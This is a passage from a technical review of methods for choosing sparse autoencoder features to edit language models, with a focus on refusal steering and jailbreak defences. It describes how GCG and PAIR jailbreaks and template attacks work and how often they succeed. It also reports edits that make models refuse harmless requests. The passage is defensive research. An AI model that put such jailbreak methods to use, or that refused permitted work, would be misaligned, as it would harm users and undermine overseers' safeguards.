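A feature with a small first estimate therefore gets a heavy penalty. If the first estimates approach the true coefficients as data accumulate, the penalty becomes far heavier on irrelevant features than on true ones, and the method finds the true features even where the ordinary lasso fails. In the three-variable example, using the lasso at k = 0.1 as the first fit lowers the condition's value from 1.33 to 0.19.

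The adaptive lasso doesn't help with near-duplicates, because its first estimates are unreliable. With least squares, each has a standard error of about 0.5. In the same 16% of datasets, x₂ gets the larger estimate, so the second fit penalizes x₁ more heavily. *Variable Selection for Highly Correlated Predictors* (Xue and Qu, 2017) also considers the adaptive lasso unsuitable when true and irrelevant variables are highly correlated. It proposes dividing each feature's penalty by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain. This penalizes redundant features more, but x₁ and x₂ are equally redundant, so the condition's value stays at 0.99.

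The elastic net adds a squared penalty to the lasso's. It minimizes

(1/2n) × squared error + k₁ × Σ|bⱼ| + (k₂/2) × Σbⱼ²

The elastic net's squared penalty is smaller when a coefficient is split between two similar features than when it is all on one. Hussami and Tibshirani (2013) explain in *A Component Lasso* that this puts an upper bound on the difference between the coefficients of highly correlated features. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.1 and no noise, the elastic net gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.47 and x₂ one of 0.38, whereas the lasso at k = 0.1 gives 0.9 and 0. The elastic net is less likely to miss the true feature, but nearly half of the edit in this example acts on the wrong one.

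Exact subset search avoids shrinkage, but it can't make up for information missing from the data. When limited to one feature, it also chooses x₂ in 16% of datasets. Xue and Qu add that such searches can be unstable in practice, and near-duplicate features are an obvious reason.

An exact search is more useful on a shortlist. With 20 candidates and at most three features per edit, the engineer can try all 1,350 sets and list every one that fits almost as well as the best. Ignoring sampling error, the mean squared error is 1.00 for x₁ alone and 1.02 for x₂ alone. If the list included both, the engineer would know not to read much into which one came first.

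### Selecting whole clusters

Another approach is to group correlated features before selection and treat each group as a single candidate. The selection method then only has to distinguish between groups, which may be much less correlated with each other. It would return x₁ and x₂ together, without identifying which one matters.

Textbooks often recommend keeping one feature from a correlated group and discarding the rest, but that makes the arbitrary choice in advance. The engineer can instead average the features. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) studies features that are noisy copies of a single hidden variable, and proves that the average predicts best when each copy's weight is inversely proportional to its noise variance. With noise variances of 0.1 and 0.3, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. The paper also proves that a good copy of an important hidden variable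 can predict better than a feature that truly affects the outcome. Selecting the better predictor suits the paper's goal of prediction, but an edit needs the feature that the model uses.

Hussami and Tibshirani's component lasso clusters the features, fits a separate lasso or elastic net within each cluster, and then rescales the clusters' predictions so that together they fit the outcome. One simulation had two uncorrelated clusters of four features. Each cluster contained two true features and two irrelevant ones, all correlated with one another at 0.8. The component lasso had a median error of 4.76, compared with 7.16 for the lasso, but its median false-positive rate was slightly higher, at 0.43 compared with 0.40. Clustering improved the predictions without separating true from irrelevant features within a cluster.

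Grouping works best when it combines different measurements of the same thing. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding patterns in DNA, fitted several simple models to predict where a certain chemical mark returns first. The models chose different features, including the number of CG pairs, the ratio of observed to expected pairs, and the number of distinct short sequences containing a CG pair. The tool merged these into one concept, the density of CG pairs, which was stable across random subsamples. It makes little difference which of these measurements a model uses, but the choice would matter if the group contained intent and vocabulary.

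### Removing shared factors first

Sometimes many features are correlated because they all partly depend on the same factor. In an effect matrix, for example, some prompts may be more sensitive than others to almost any edit, which would make many columns rise and fall together.

Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, separate each feature into a shared part and its own part:

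xⱼ = loadingⱼ × shared factor + own partⱼ

There can be several shared factors. The method estimates them with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that account for most of the variation. It then runs a regression on the factors and the own parts, penalizing only the own parts. Fan and colleagues prove that this finds the true features as data accumulate, provided that the own parts are only weakly correlated and some further conditions hold.

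Removing the shared factor can help considerably. With ten true features, all with positive coefficients, and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of features, removing it lowers the value of the irrepresentable condition from 8/8.2, or about 0.98, to about 0.

The method doesn't work for an isolated pair. It assumes that each factor influences a substantial share of all the features, but x₁ and x₂ share something that no other feature has. Removing their common part anyway would mean subtracting their average, leaving (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2. These are exact negatives of each other, so the lasso has no basis for selecting one over the other.

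If many features track harmful intent, the factor they share may be the mechanism, and the parts specific to each feature may be irrelevant details. An edit that needs the shared factor isn't sparse, because the factor is a combination of all the features.

### Stability selection and split votes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection to discard features that the lasso selects by chance. The method repeatedly draws a random half of the observations, runs the lasso on that half, and records which features the lasso selects. It keeps the features selected in at least a set fraction of the runs.

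The guarantee concerns features that the lasso rarely selects. Suppose that the lasso selects an average of 20 out of 1,000 features from half of the data. Consider the features with at most a 2% chance of selection. At a threshold of 60%, stability selection returns on average at most

0.02 / (2 × 0.6 − 1) × 20 = 2

of them. A proxy that the lasso selects in most subsamples isn't covered, so a stable proxy passes.

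Near-duplicates can fail even when they carry the strongest signal. Faletto and Bien analyze an outcome that depends on a hidden variable and, less strongly, on a separate feature. The data include two equally good copies of the hidden variable. The lasso tends to select one copy at random and then the separate feature, so each copy's average share of the votes approaches 50%. The table shows what happens when the votes split evenly.

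| Candidate | Share of subsamples | Result at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 50% | Rejected |
| Second copy | 50% | Rejected |
| Weaker separate feature | 100% | Selected |
| Either copy, counted as a cluster | 100% | Selected |

The last row shows Faletto and Bien's remedy, which counts a cluster as selected whenever the lasso selects any of its members. They prove that the same type of guarantee then holds for clusters. In a simulation with ten copies, ordinary stability selection ranked the copies below many of the weaker features, and its predictions were worse than the lasso's for most model sizes.

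Two equally good copies each get half the votes on average across datasets, but the split within one dataset is often uneven because random halves of the same data tend to favour the same copy. In the example with x₁ and x₂, if the lasso selects only one of them each time, x₁ gets about 76% of the votes on average and x₂ gets 24%. At a correlation of 0.999, the averages are about 59% and 41%, but the shares vary widely between datasets. x₁ reaches a 60% threshold in slightly more than half of datasets, x₂ does in about 28%, and neither does in about 19%. If two correlated features have vote shares that add up to about 100%, an engineer should therefore count their votes together.

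### Knockoffs

The knockoff method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. For each feature, it generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, without using the outcome. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other original features as the originals do.

The analyst fits a model to the features and knockoffs together and gives each feature a score, such as the size of its lasso coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. The method selects features with scores of at least t, using the lowest t for which

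(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ target rate

For example, 30 features above t and 2 below −t give (1 + 2)/30, which just meets a 10% target. Even with no negative scores, the method must select at least ten features to meet that target, so it can't return an edit with only one or two.

A feature counts as irrelevant if it has no association with the outcome once all the other features are known. By this definition, two exact duplicates are both irrelevant, because neither adds information once the other is known. A true feature adds only a little information beyond its near-duplicate.

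The usual way of generating knockoffs makes this harder. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard formula for features with variance 1. The correlation between each feature and its own knockoff is 1 − s, where s is the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. That eigenvalue is close to 0 when some combination of the features nearly cancels out. For x₁ and x₂ it is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so s is 0.02. Each feature then has a correlation of 0.98 with its knockoff and can rarely score clearly higher than it.

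The low correlation between features and knockoffs that most methods aim for isn't enough either. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, show that when every pair of features has the same correlation of at least 0.5, this approach makes the sum of a feature and its knockoff the same for every feature. For the pair in the example,

x₁ = x₂ + (knockoff of x₂) − (knockoff of x₁)

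The lasso can therefore replace a true feature with others and their knockoffs. Spector and Janson prove that, under their assumptions, the share of true features found then goes to zero as the problem grows, even with a very strong signal. Their alternative generates knockoffs that make each original feature as hard as possible to reconstruct. In many of their simulations with correlated features, it found far more true features, and it never did much worse. But no choice of knockoffs can change the correlation between x₁ and x₂, which leaves only 2% of the variance of x₁ independent of x₂.

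Group knockoffs avoid that limit by testing whether a whole group of features adds information. Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, found that this method controlled false discoveries and made substantially more discoveries. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) recommends this approach for genetic data, where highly correlated features are common. For x₁ and x₂, a group test assesses whether the pair matters, which is much easier to determine than which member does.

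### Knockoffs on SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to features of Pythia-70M, a small open model, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features, fitted a sparse logistic regression to the labels, and selected 129 features at a 10% target. The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious.

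The result is limited evidence about mechanism because the experiment used the human label as its outcome and didn't measure what Pythia-70M did with the sentence. A feature that tracks sentiment could pass even if it had no effect on the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method finds associations, which need not be causal. The test also controlled only for the other 511 features, so a feature could pass because it correlates with one of the thousands left out.

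The 10% guarantee is approximate too. It requires knockoffs that follow the same distribution as the features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with matching means and covariances. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, while a normally distributed knockoff can be negative and is practically never zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. Spector and Janson cite evidence that knockoffs tolerate moderate errors in the assumed distribution, so the list may still be useful, but nobody has shown that the 10% limit holds for it. Even an exact guarantee would limit only the average error rate over repeated studies, so it would not mean that at most 10% of these 129 features are false, as Enkhbayar suggests.

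The 383 rejected features aren't necessarily noise. Enkhbayar used the version of the method with a single s for all 512 features. If the features have variance 1, one pair with a correlation of 0.99 would limit s to 0.02, even for features unrelated to that pair. Many true features could then fail to score higher than their knockoffs.

Enkhbayar also interprets negative scores as a sign that a feature is misleading. But irrelevant features should have negative scores about half the time, and the method relies on this to estimate errors. Among the rejected features, 203 had positive scores and 180 didn't, which is close to an even split. Spector and Janson show that true features can also get large negative scores when other features and knockoffs can reconstruct them.

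As further evidence, the study reports that selected features had scores 5.4 times as large as rejected ones, but a large gap is inevitable because the method selected features for their high scores. The reported 77.4% accuracy comes from the training data, so it doesn't measure how well the features predict sentiment in new sentences. The 129 features are best treated as candidates for an ablation experiment.

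### Switching features off at random

An engineer can separate the effects of correlated features by removing them at random. On each run, the engineer flips a coin for every candidate feature, removes the feature's contribution if the coin lands tails, and records the score. A regression of the score on the coin flips then estimates each feature's effect. The flips are independent, so the regression's columns are almost uncorrelated even if the features always fire together.

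Suppose the model uses an intent feature with an effect of 1 on the score, and another feature is active on exactly the same prompts but has no effect.

| Intent feature | Unused feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

Switching off intent lowers the score by 1 on average, and switching off the other feature has no effect on it. More ordinary data could not have shown this, because ordinary data contain only the first row and prompts where neither feature is active.

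Randomization also reduces the number of observations needed. At a correlation of 0.99, only about 2% of each feature's variation is independent of the other, so estimating their separate effects takes about 50 times as many observations as with independent features. With independent coin flips, 1,600 runs give a standard error of 0.05 for each effect if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Using the same prompts under many combinations and subtracting each prompt's average score keeps differences between prompts from adding to the noise.

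Switching off half of a large dictionary would probably wreck the model's output, so the engineer needs either a shortlist of features or a lower chance of removing each one. Removing each feature 5% of the time, rather than 50%, takes about five times as many runs for the same precision. Interactions between features also affect the estimates, but Ma and colleagues found that removal effects are nearly additive for small sets of active features, which supports using this design for a shortlist.

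The experiment estimates each feature's effect on the given prompts. In the toy model of refusal, removing either the intent feature or the vocabulary feature lowers the score of every harmful request with alarming words by 1. Because the two estimates are equal, finding out which feature will still be right on a polite harmful request requires different prompts.

### Prompts in which intent and vocabulary come apart

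The engineer needs requests with both properties, only the first, only the second, and neither. The table shows how much the refusal score falls when the engineer ablates one of three candidate features. The third candidate fires only when a request has both properties, which might happen if the SAE has merged or split concepts.

| Request | Ablate intent | Ablate vocabulary | Ablate the combined feature |
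|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, plain words | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, alarming words | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, plain words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most collections contain mainly harmful requests with alarming words and harmless requests in plain words, on which the intent, vocabulary and combined features are identical. Harmful requests in plain words separate intent from the other two features. Harmless requests with alarming words are also needed, because only they separate vocabulary from the combined feature.

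A few counterexamples may not be enough for the lasso to select the right feature. Suppose there are 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the target is to raise a score by 2 on the harmful ones and leave it unchanged on the harmless ones. The edits push a feature only where it is active. One unit of intent raises the score by 1, and one unit of vocabulary raises it by 1.25. In the table, a "typical" request is harmful with alarming words or harmless with plain words.

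| Typical requests of each type | Share of the target that vocabulary alone can explain | Value of the irrepresentable condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 95 of 100 | 90% | 1.19 |
| 80 of 100 | 64% | 1.00 |
| 50 of 100 | 25% | 0.63 |

An edit to intent explains the whole target in every row, so an exact search would find intent with five counterexamples of each type. The lasso would still include vocabulary because the condition fails. To exclude vocabulary, it needs more than 20 of the 100 harmful requests to be in plain words. Weighting the rare combinations more heavily in the fit has the same effect as adding copies of them, but a handful of prompts can't represent every way to make a harmful request politely.

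New prompts can introduce new correlations. If every polite harmful request is long and every alarming one is short, a feature for length could replace vocabulary as the proxy. The engineer can reduce this risk by writing matched sets of four requests about the same subject, of similar length and format, and having different people write them. Searches for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features show that a cue can easily go unnoticed until someone deliberately varies it.

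Some combinations of active and inactive features may be impossible to produce with any prompt. For example, if one feature represents weapons and another represents weapons or tools, no prompt activates the first without the second. The engineer can still use prompts about tools to test the broader feature on its own. If two features coincide on every possible prompt, the choice of which to edit may not matter for those prompts, though the two edits could still have different side effects.

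### Relations that hold across prompt sources

To write crossed prompts, an engineer must already suspect the right feature of being a proxy. Alternatively, the engineer can collect prompts from several sources and look for features whose relation to the outcome stays the same across sources. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test now called invariant causal prediction.

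The method assumes that the sources may differ in any way except one. The outcome must depend on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, with the same distribution of noise. The procedure has two steps:

- For every possible set of features, test whether a regression of the outcome on that set has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in all sources.
- Return the features that belong to every set that passes.

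Suppose a model's refusal score depends only on intent, plus noise. In source A, half of the requests are harmful and 95% are typical in the sense used above. In source B, 20% are harmful, and alarming words are unrelated to intent. In the fitted equations, I is 1 if a request has harmful intent and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if it has alarming words and 0 otherwise.

| Features in the set | Average score in source A | Average score in source B | Passes |
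|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Vocabulary | 0.05 + 0.9V | 0.2 | No |
| Intent | I | I | Yes |
| Both | I | I | Yes |

Two sets pass, and the method returns intent because it is the only feature they share. Vocabulary predicts refusals well in source A, where its coefficient is 0.9, but the coefficient falls to 0 in source B.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every feature common to all passing sets is a true cause. The method can therefore miss causes, but it has at most a 5% chance of returning any false ones.

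The method returns nothing when even the empty set passes. This happens when there is only one source, and so nothing to compare, or when the sources are too similar or there is too little data to reveal a difference. If both sources in the example had the same share of harmful requests, the average score and its variance would be the same in each. The empty set would then pass and the method would return nothing, even though vocabulary on its own would still fail.

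Near-duplicates also lead to an empty result, because one passing set may contain x₁ and another x₂, with no feature in both. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, found this when looking for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as the sources. Three sets passed. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, while the other two contained infant mortality and other variables. The two mortality rates are highly correlated, and no variable appeared in all three sets.

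They look for a "defining set", a smallest possible group that includes at least one member of every passing set. Infant and under-five mortality are one such group. With the chosen error rate of 10%, there is 90% confidence that at least one of the two is a cause. The models also made similar predictions about the effect of changing both rates together, but different predictions about changing either one alone. For an engineer, this would support editing the pair but not a particular member.

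Finally, every set may fail the test. Peters and colleagues return nothing in this case too, but *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) returns all the variables because the data have not excluded any. Either way, the engineer should conclude that an assumption is wrong. A source might have a system prompt that makes the model refuse more often, whatever the request, or the dictionary might lack a relevant feature. The relation might also be nonlinear. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give examples in which a linear test on nonlinear data returns the wrong variables, so the guarantee no longer holds.

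An engineer with only one collection can split it into sources by language or subject, but not by anything the outcome influences, such as whether the model refused. Ablating features at random can also create a source in which they no longer fire together. The number of possible feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million with 20 features, so the method needs a shortlist.

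The answer also depends on the outcome the engineer chooses. If the refusal score is intent plus vocabulary, the method should return both, because both cause refusals. To find the features for refusing only harmful requests, the engineer has to specify the change they want on each prompt and test whether an edit with fixed strengths achieves it in every source.

### When to select a group

Selecting a group of features is right when its members are interchangeable on all the inputs that matter, or when the available data can't separate them. Editing the whole group is safe only if the members are interchangeable. In the toy model, boosting intent and vocabulary equally gives a polite harmful request the same score as a harmless request with alarming words, so at any strength the edit makes the model refuse both or neither. If the data can't separate the members, the engineer should report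 the group as unresolved and collect better prompts before deploying the edit.

| Kind of correlation | Suitable method | When to report a group |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature overlaps with several true ones | Adaptive lasso after a lightly penalized first fit, or exact search on a shortlist | Several sets fit almost equally well |
| Many features follow a common factor | Remove the factor first | The factor itself accounts for most of the effect |
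| A few features are near-duplicates | Stability selection with votes by cluster, or group knockoffs if at least ten groups are likely to be relevant | Nearly always |
| Features fire together, but some may be inert | Random ablation | Several members have real effects and the prompts don't separate them |
| Features with real effects coincide on the fitting prompts | Prompts that combine the properties in every possible way | No one can write prompts that separate them |
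| The correlation varies between prompt sources | Invariant causal prediction | Passing sets contain different members of the same group |
| Directions are nearly identical | Merge the features, since steering either has almost the same effect | Always |

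## Testing whether a sparse safety fix holds on new inputs

After choosing an edit, an engineer still has to find out whether it keeps working on prompts unlike those used to fit it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments where a wanted and an unwanted cue always occur together in the fitting data but independently in the test data. Studies of refusal and jailbreaks are closer to what a safety engineer needs, but in those studies nobody knows the right features in advance.

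### Profession and gender in biographies

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran such an experiment on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

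The classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of the balanced biographies, and its answer matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) for 87.4%. It was therefore right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. A held-out test that kept the original correlation between gender and profession would have shown only the 99% accuracy.

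Their method for repairing the classifier, called SHIFT, has four steps:

- Estimate from gradients how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
- Read the texts on which each feature is active and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
- Ablate the irrelevant features.
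- Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biographies with those features still ablated.

In the table, an answer that ignores gender would match it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Right profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
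| 55 features chosen using the balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

### What supplied the missing information

Nothing in the training biographies favored profession over gender. The people who read the features preferred profession because they knew what the classifier was for. They used no new labels, and their choices worked at least as well as choices made with the balanced labels.

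The SAE helped by providing features that a person could recognize and remove separately. Marks and colleagues also tried neurons but abandoned them because they could interpret almost none. The short list helped too, since a person can feasibly read 67 features but not the whole dictionary. Retraining then worked on the same biographies that had produced the flawed original classifier, because the gender features were no longer available and the biographies had always contained enough information to learn the professions.

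Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the lasso in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a sparse classifier to the SAE features and ranks them by coefficient size. This didn't separate gender from profession, so gender features still appeared among the important ones and a person still had to pick them out. The computation was faster, taking 37 seconds on Pythia-70M compared with 258 for SHIFT, not counting the time spent reading features.

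Retraining mattered more in a larger model. In Gemma-2-2B, the original classifier's accuracy on its worst group was only 4.1%. Ablating the gender features raised this to 50.5%, and retraining raised it to 92.9%. An engineer who skipped the retraining might mistakenly conclude that the ablated features were the wrong ones.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human reader in one of two ways. It either uses a language model to judge the features or trains a probe on gender labels and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe. The missing information then comes from what the language model has learned about word meanings, or from the gender labels. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method from Casademunt and colleagues, ablates unwanted concepts during fine-tuning to change what the model learns from the data. In that method,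 whoever chooses the concepts supplies the missing information.

Gender is an easy case because a reader can recognize it and knows that it shouldn't matter. Marks and colleagues also worry about models trained on human feedback, where doing what overseers approve of and doing what is desirable may earn the same rewards throughout training. A feature for pleasing the overseer might be much harder to recognize from a list of example texts.

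### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a safety fix that changes only one of the SAE's 24,576 features in Phi-3 Mini, a small model with existing safety training. To choose the feature, they took those that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, tried amplifying them on 250 other prompts, and picked the one that increased refusals most consistently. The edit clamps the feature's activation to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

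| Measure | No edit | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Safety instruction in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
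| General-knowledge accuracy (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics accuracy (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The edit increases refusals well beyond prompts about Molotov cocktails, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On Wild Guard, clamping to 10 multiplied the odds of refusal by about 7 for harmful prompts and by about 11 for harmless ones. An edit that acted on the recognition of harm should have raised the odds much more for harmful prompts, so this one looks more like a general push towards refusing.

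XSTest contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that use alarming words, like the earlier question about killing a Python process. Clamping to 10 raised the refusal rate by 14.8 percentage points on the harmless prompts but by only 1.5 points on the harmful ones, since the model already refused 90.5% of those. Most of the extra refusals on this test were therefore mistakes.

The lost accuracy seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value on every input. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and clamping an unrelated philosophy feature also lowered the scores, in some cases by more than clamping the refusal feature did. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%, so the tradeoff isn't specific to Phi-3 Mini.

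The defence's effectiveness depends heavily on the attack. GCG, an automated attack, appends a string of text optimized to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". Clamping the refusal feature and the runner-up to 6 cut GCG's success rate from 53.8% to 3.3%. PAIR uses another language model to write and revise persuasive prompts. Clamping the refusal feature alone to 6 cut PAIR's success rate only from 91.4% to 82.0%, and it took a clamp of 12 to reduce it to 10%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the GCG defence used an extra feature. Still, an engineer who tested only GCG would have greatly overestimated how well a clamp of 6 works against PAIR.

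### Fixes for over-refusal

Some models have the opposite problem and refuse too many harmless requests. In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues added the directions of individual SAE features to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measured both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and selected features that kept both low. According to the abstract, editing one such feature reduces over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and works better than earlier dense edits.

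The selected features relate to sentence structure, which has no obvious connection to judging harm. Their labels may not describe what steering them does. But the edit may also work by making the model more compliant in general, which could weaken its resistance to jailbreaks.

That happened with dense edits in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026), which used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the results below, the fitting data included harmful requests paired with refusals, so the methods were fitted to preserve safety as well as reduce over-refusal. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calculated from the reported changes. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

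| Method | Compliance with harmless requests that seem harmful | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety when a jailbreak precedes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Partial orthogonalization | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

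Partial orthogonalization removes the edit's component along the direction for refusing harmful requests. It would pass most reviews because it eliminated over-refusal on this test and lowered safety on plain harmful requests by only 0.03, but it also reduced safety against jailbreaks by almost half. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, safety on plain harmful requests changed by between −0.10 and +0.05, while safety against jailbreaks fell every time, by 0.05 to 0.30.

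Goyal and Daumé III suggest a reason. They plotted activations from one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and found that jailbreaks moved harmful requests close to harmless ones. An edit that increases compliance in that region would also increase compliance with disguised harmful requests. The plot shows only two dimensions of the activations, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Goyal and Daumé III saw the same pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory. The models still answered well without a document, but irrelevant documents misled them more easily. They didn't test SAE edits, but sparsity alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the prompts used to fit the edit would still contain no disguised harmful requests.

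### CC-Delta and unfamiliar jailbreaks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes disguised requests in the fitting data. Its method, CC-Delta, uses pairs of prompts in which the same harmful request appears once on its own and once inside a jailbreak template. It compares SAE activations only on the words of the request. A feature that responds equally to the harmful intent in both prompts shows no difference, so only the features that the template changes remain.

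A statistical test then discards features with inconsistent differences. CC-Delta ranks the remaining features by the size of their median difference relative to its spread, and shifts the top ones back towards their values on the plain request. If a feature averages 3 on the plain request and 1 inside the jailbreak, the edit adds 2 times a strength that the engineer chooses.

Assogba and colleagues fitted the CC-Delta edit on five template attacks in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested it on unfamiliar attacks: a differently structured template, six attacks that rewrite the request, and PAIR. To compare methods, they limited how much any measure of general ability could fall and chose each method's safest setting within that limit. CC-Delta gave a better tradeoff between safety and general ability than dense steering in every model, including on the unfamiliar attacks.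 Latent adversarial training, a fine-tuning method that used more data, reached higher peak safety in three of the four models.

Effective protection often required editing tens to hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE defences, including the one in Phi-3 Mini, performed poorly partly because they edited only a handful. The choice of features also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the word matching or the statistical test worsened the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, and with both removed, the edit made the model safe but nearly useless.

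Assogba and colleagues point out that, for fixed settings, the edit adds the same dense vector to the activations every time. It is sparse in SAE features but operates exactly like ordinary steering, so its advantage must come from a better choice of direction and not from changing fewer activations.

Assogba and colleagues conclude that the features are tied to how jailbreaks work, not to surface formatting. The results on rewritten requests are good evidence that the features aren't just a proxy that depends on the five templates. But the features might still respond to any elaborate context, such as role-play, whatever the request inside it. The fitting pairs contained only harmful requests, and the main measure of general ability combined knowledge, instruction-following and fluency but didn't count refusals of harmless requests. Placing harmless requests in the same templates would test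 whether the features respond to context alone. There is some reason for concern, because the model got worse at following instructions roughly in step with its gains in safety.

### Predicting side effects before an edit

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* predicts a feature's side effects from statistics that require no steering, which avoids the many runs needed to steer every candidate. These statistics include how many other directions lie close to the feature's own, how often the feature fires together with others, and how strongly its direction affects next-word scores directly. The study fitted a regression on 300 features in each of four models and used it to rank features not used in the fit. It then steered the best-ranked and worst-ranked features on new passages from Wikipedia.

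It measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts. It also measured how many later features changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the best-ranked features disturbed 26% fewer other features than the worst-ranked ones, but their effects weren't reliably more consistent. In Pythia-70M, only consistency improved. In GPT-2, both improved, with 13% less disturbance. In Gemma-2-2B, the only gain was a 4% reduction in disturbance. The most useful statistic also differed between models. With a dictionary four times as large, Llama's best-ranked features had more consistent effects but no longer caused less disturbance.

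For each model and dictionary, an engineer would therefore have to steer a few hundred features to fit the regression. That could still be worthwhile if there are thousands of candidates to choose from. But the study steered features by one unit on encyclopedia text, so a good ranking doesn't show that a strong safety edit will leave other abilities intact.

### Whether locating a mechanism makes a fix last

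*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that an edit to a fact works best where the model stores or computes that fact. Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, which disrupts the model's input and then restores activations in one place at a time to see where the right answer returns. They then used ROME, an editing method, to change the weights of a single layer so that the model would give a false answer.

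In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. With so little variation, using causal tracing to find where a fact is stored hardly helps in choosing a layer to edit. A successful edit is also poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

This result concerns whether the edit produces the requested answer, the easiest of the four meanings of "works". An edit in the right place might still be more robust to rephrasing or later training, but a high success score can't show whether it is.

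Later training is a particular concern for unlearning, where the goal is to remove knowledge from a model. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which SAE steering suppressed knowledge of biology. An engineer can check how lasting such a fix is with a relearning test, fine-tuning the edited model on a small part of the unwanted material and measuring how quickly it recovers the rest. A model that has lost the knowledge should relearn it about as slowly as a similar model that never had it would learn it. Fast recovery means the knowledge was still there and the edit had only blocked its use.

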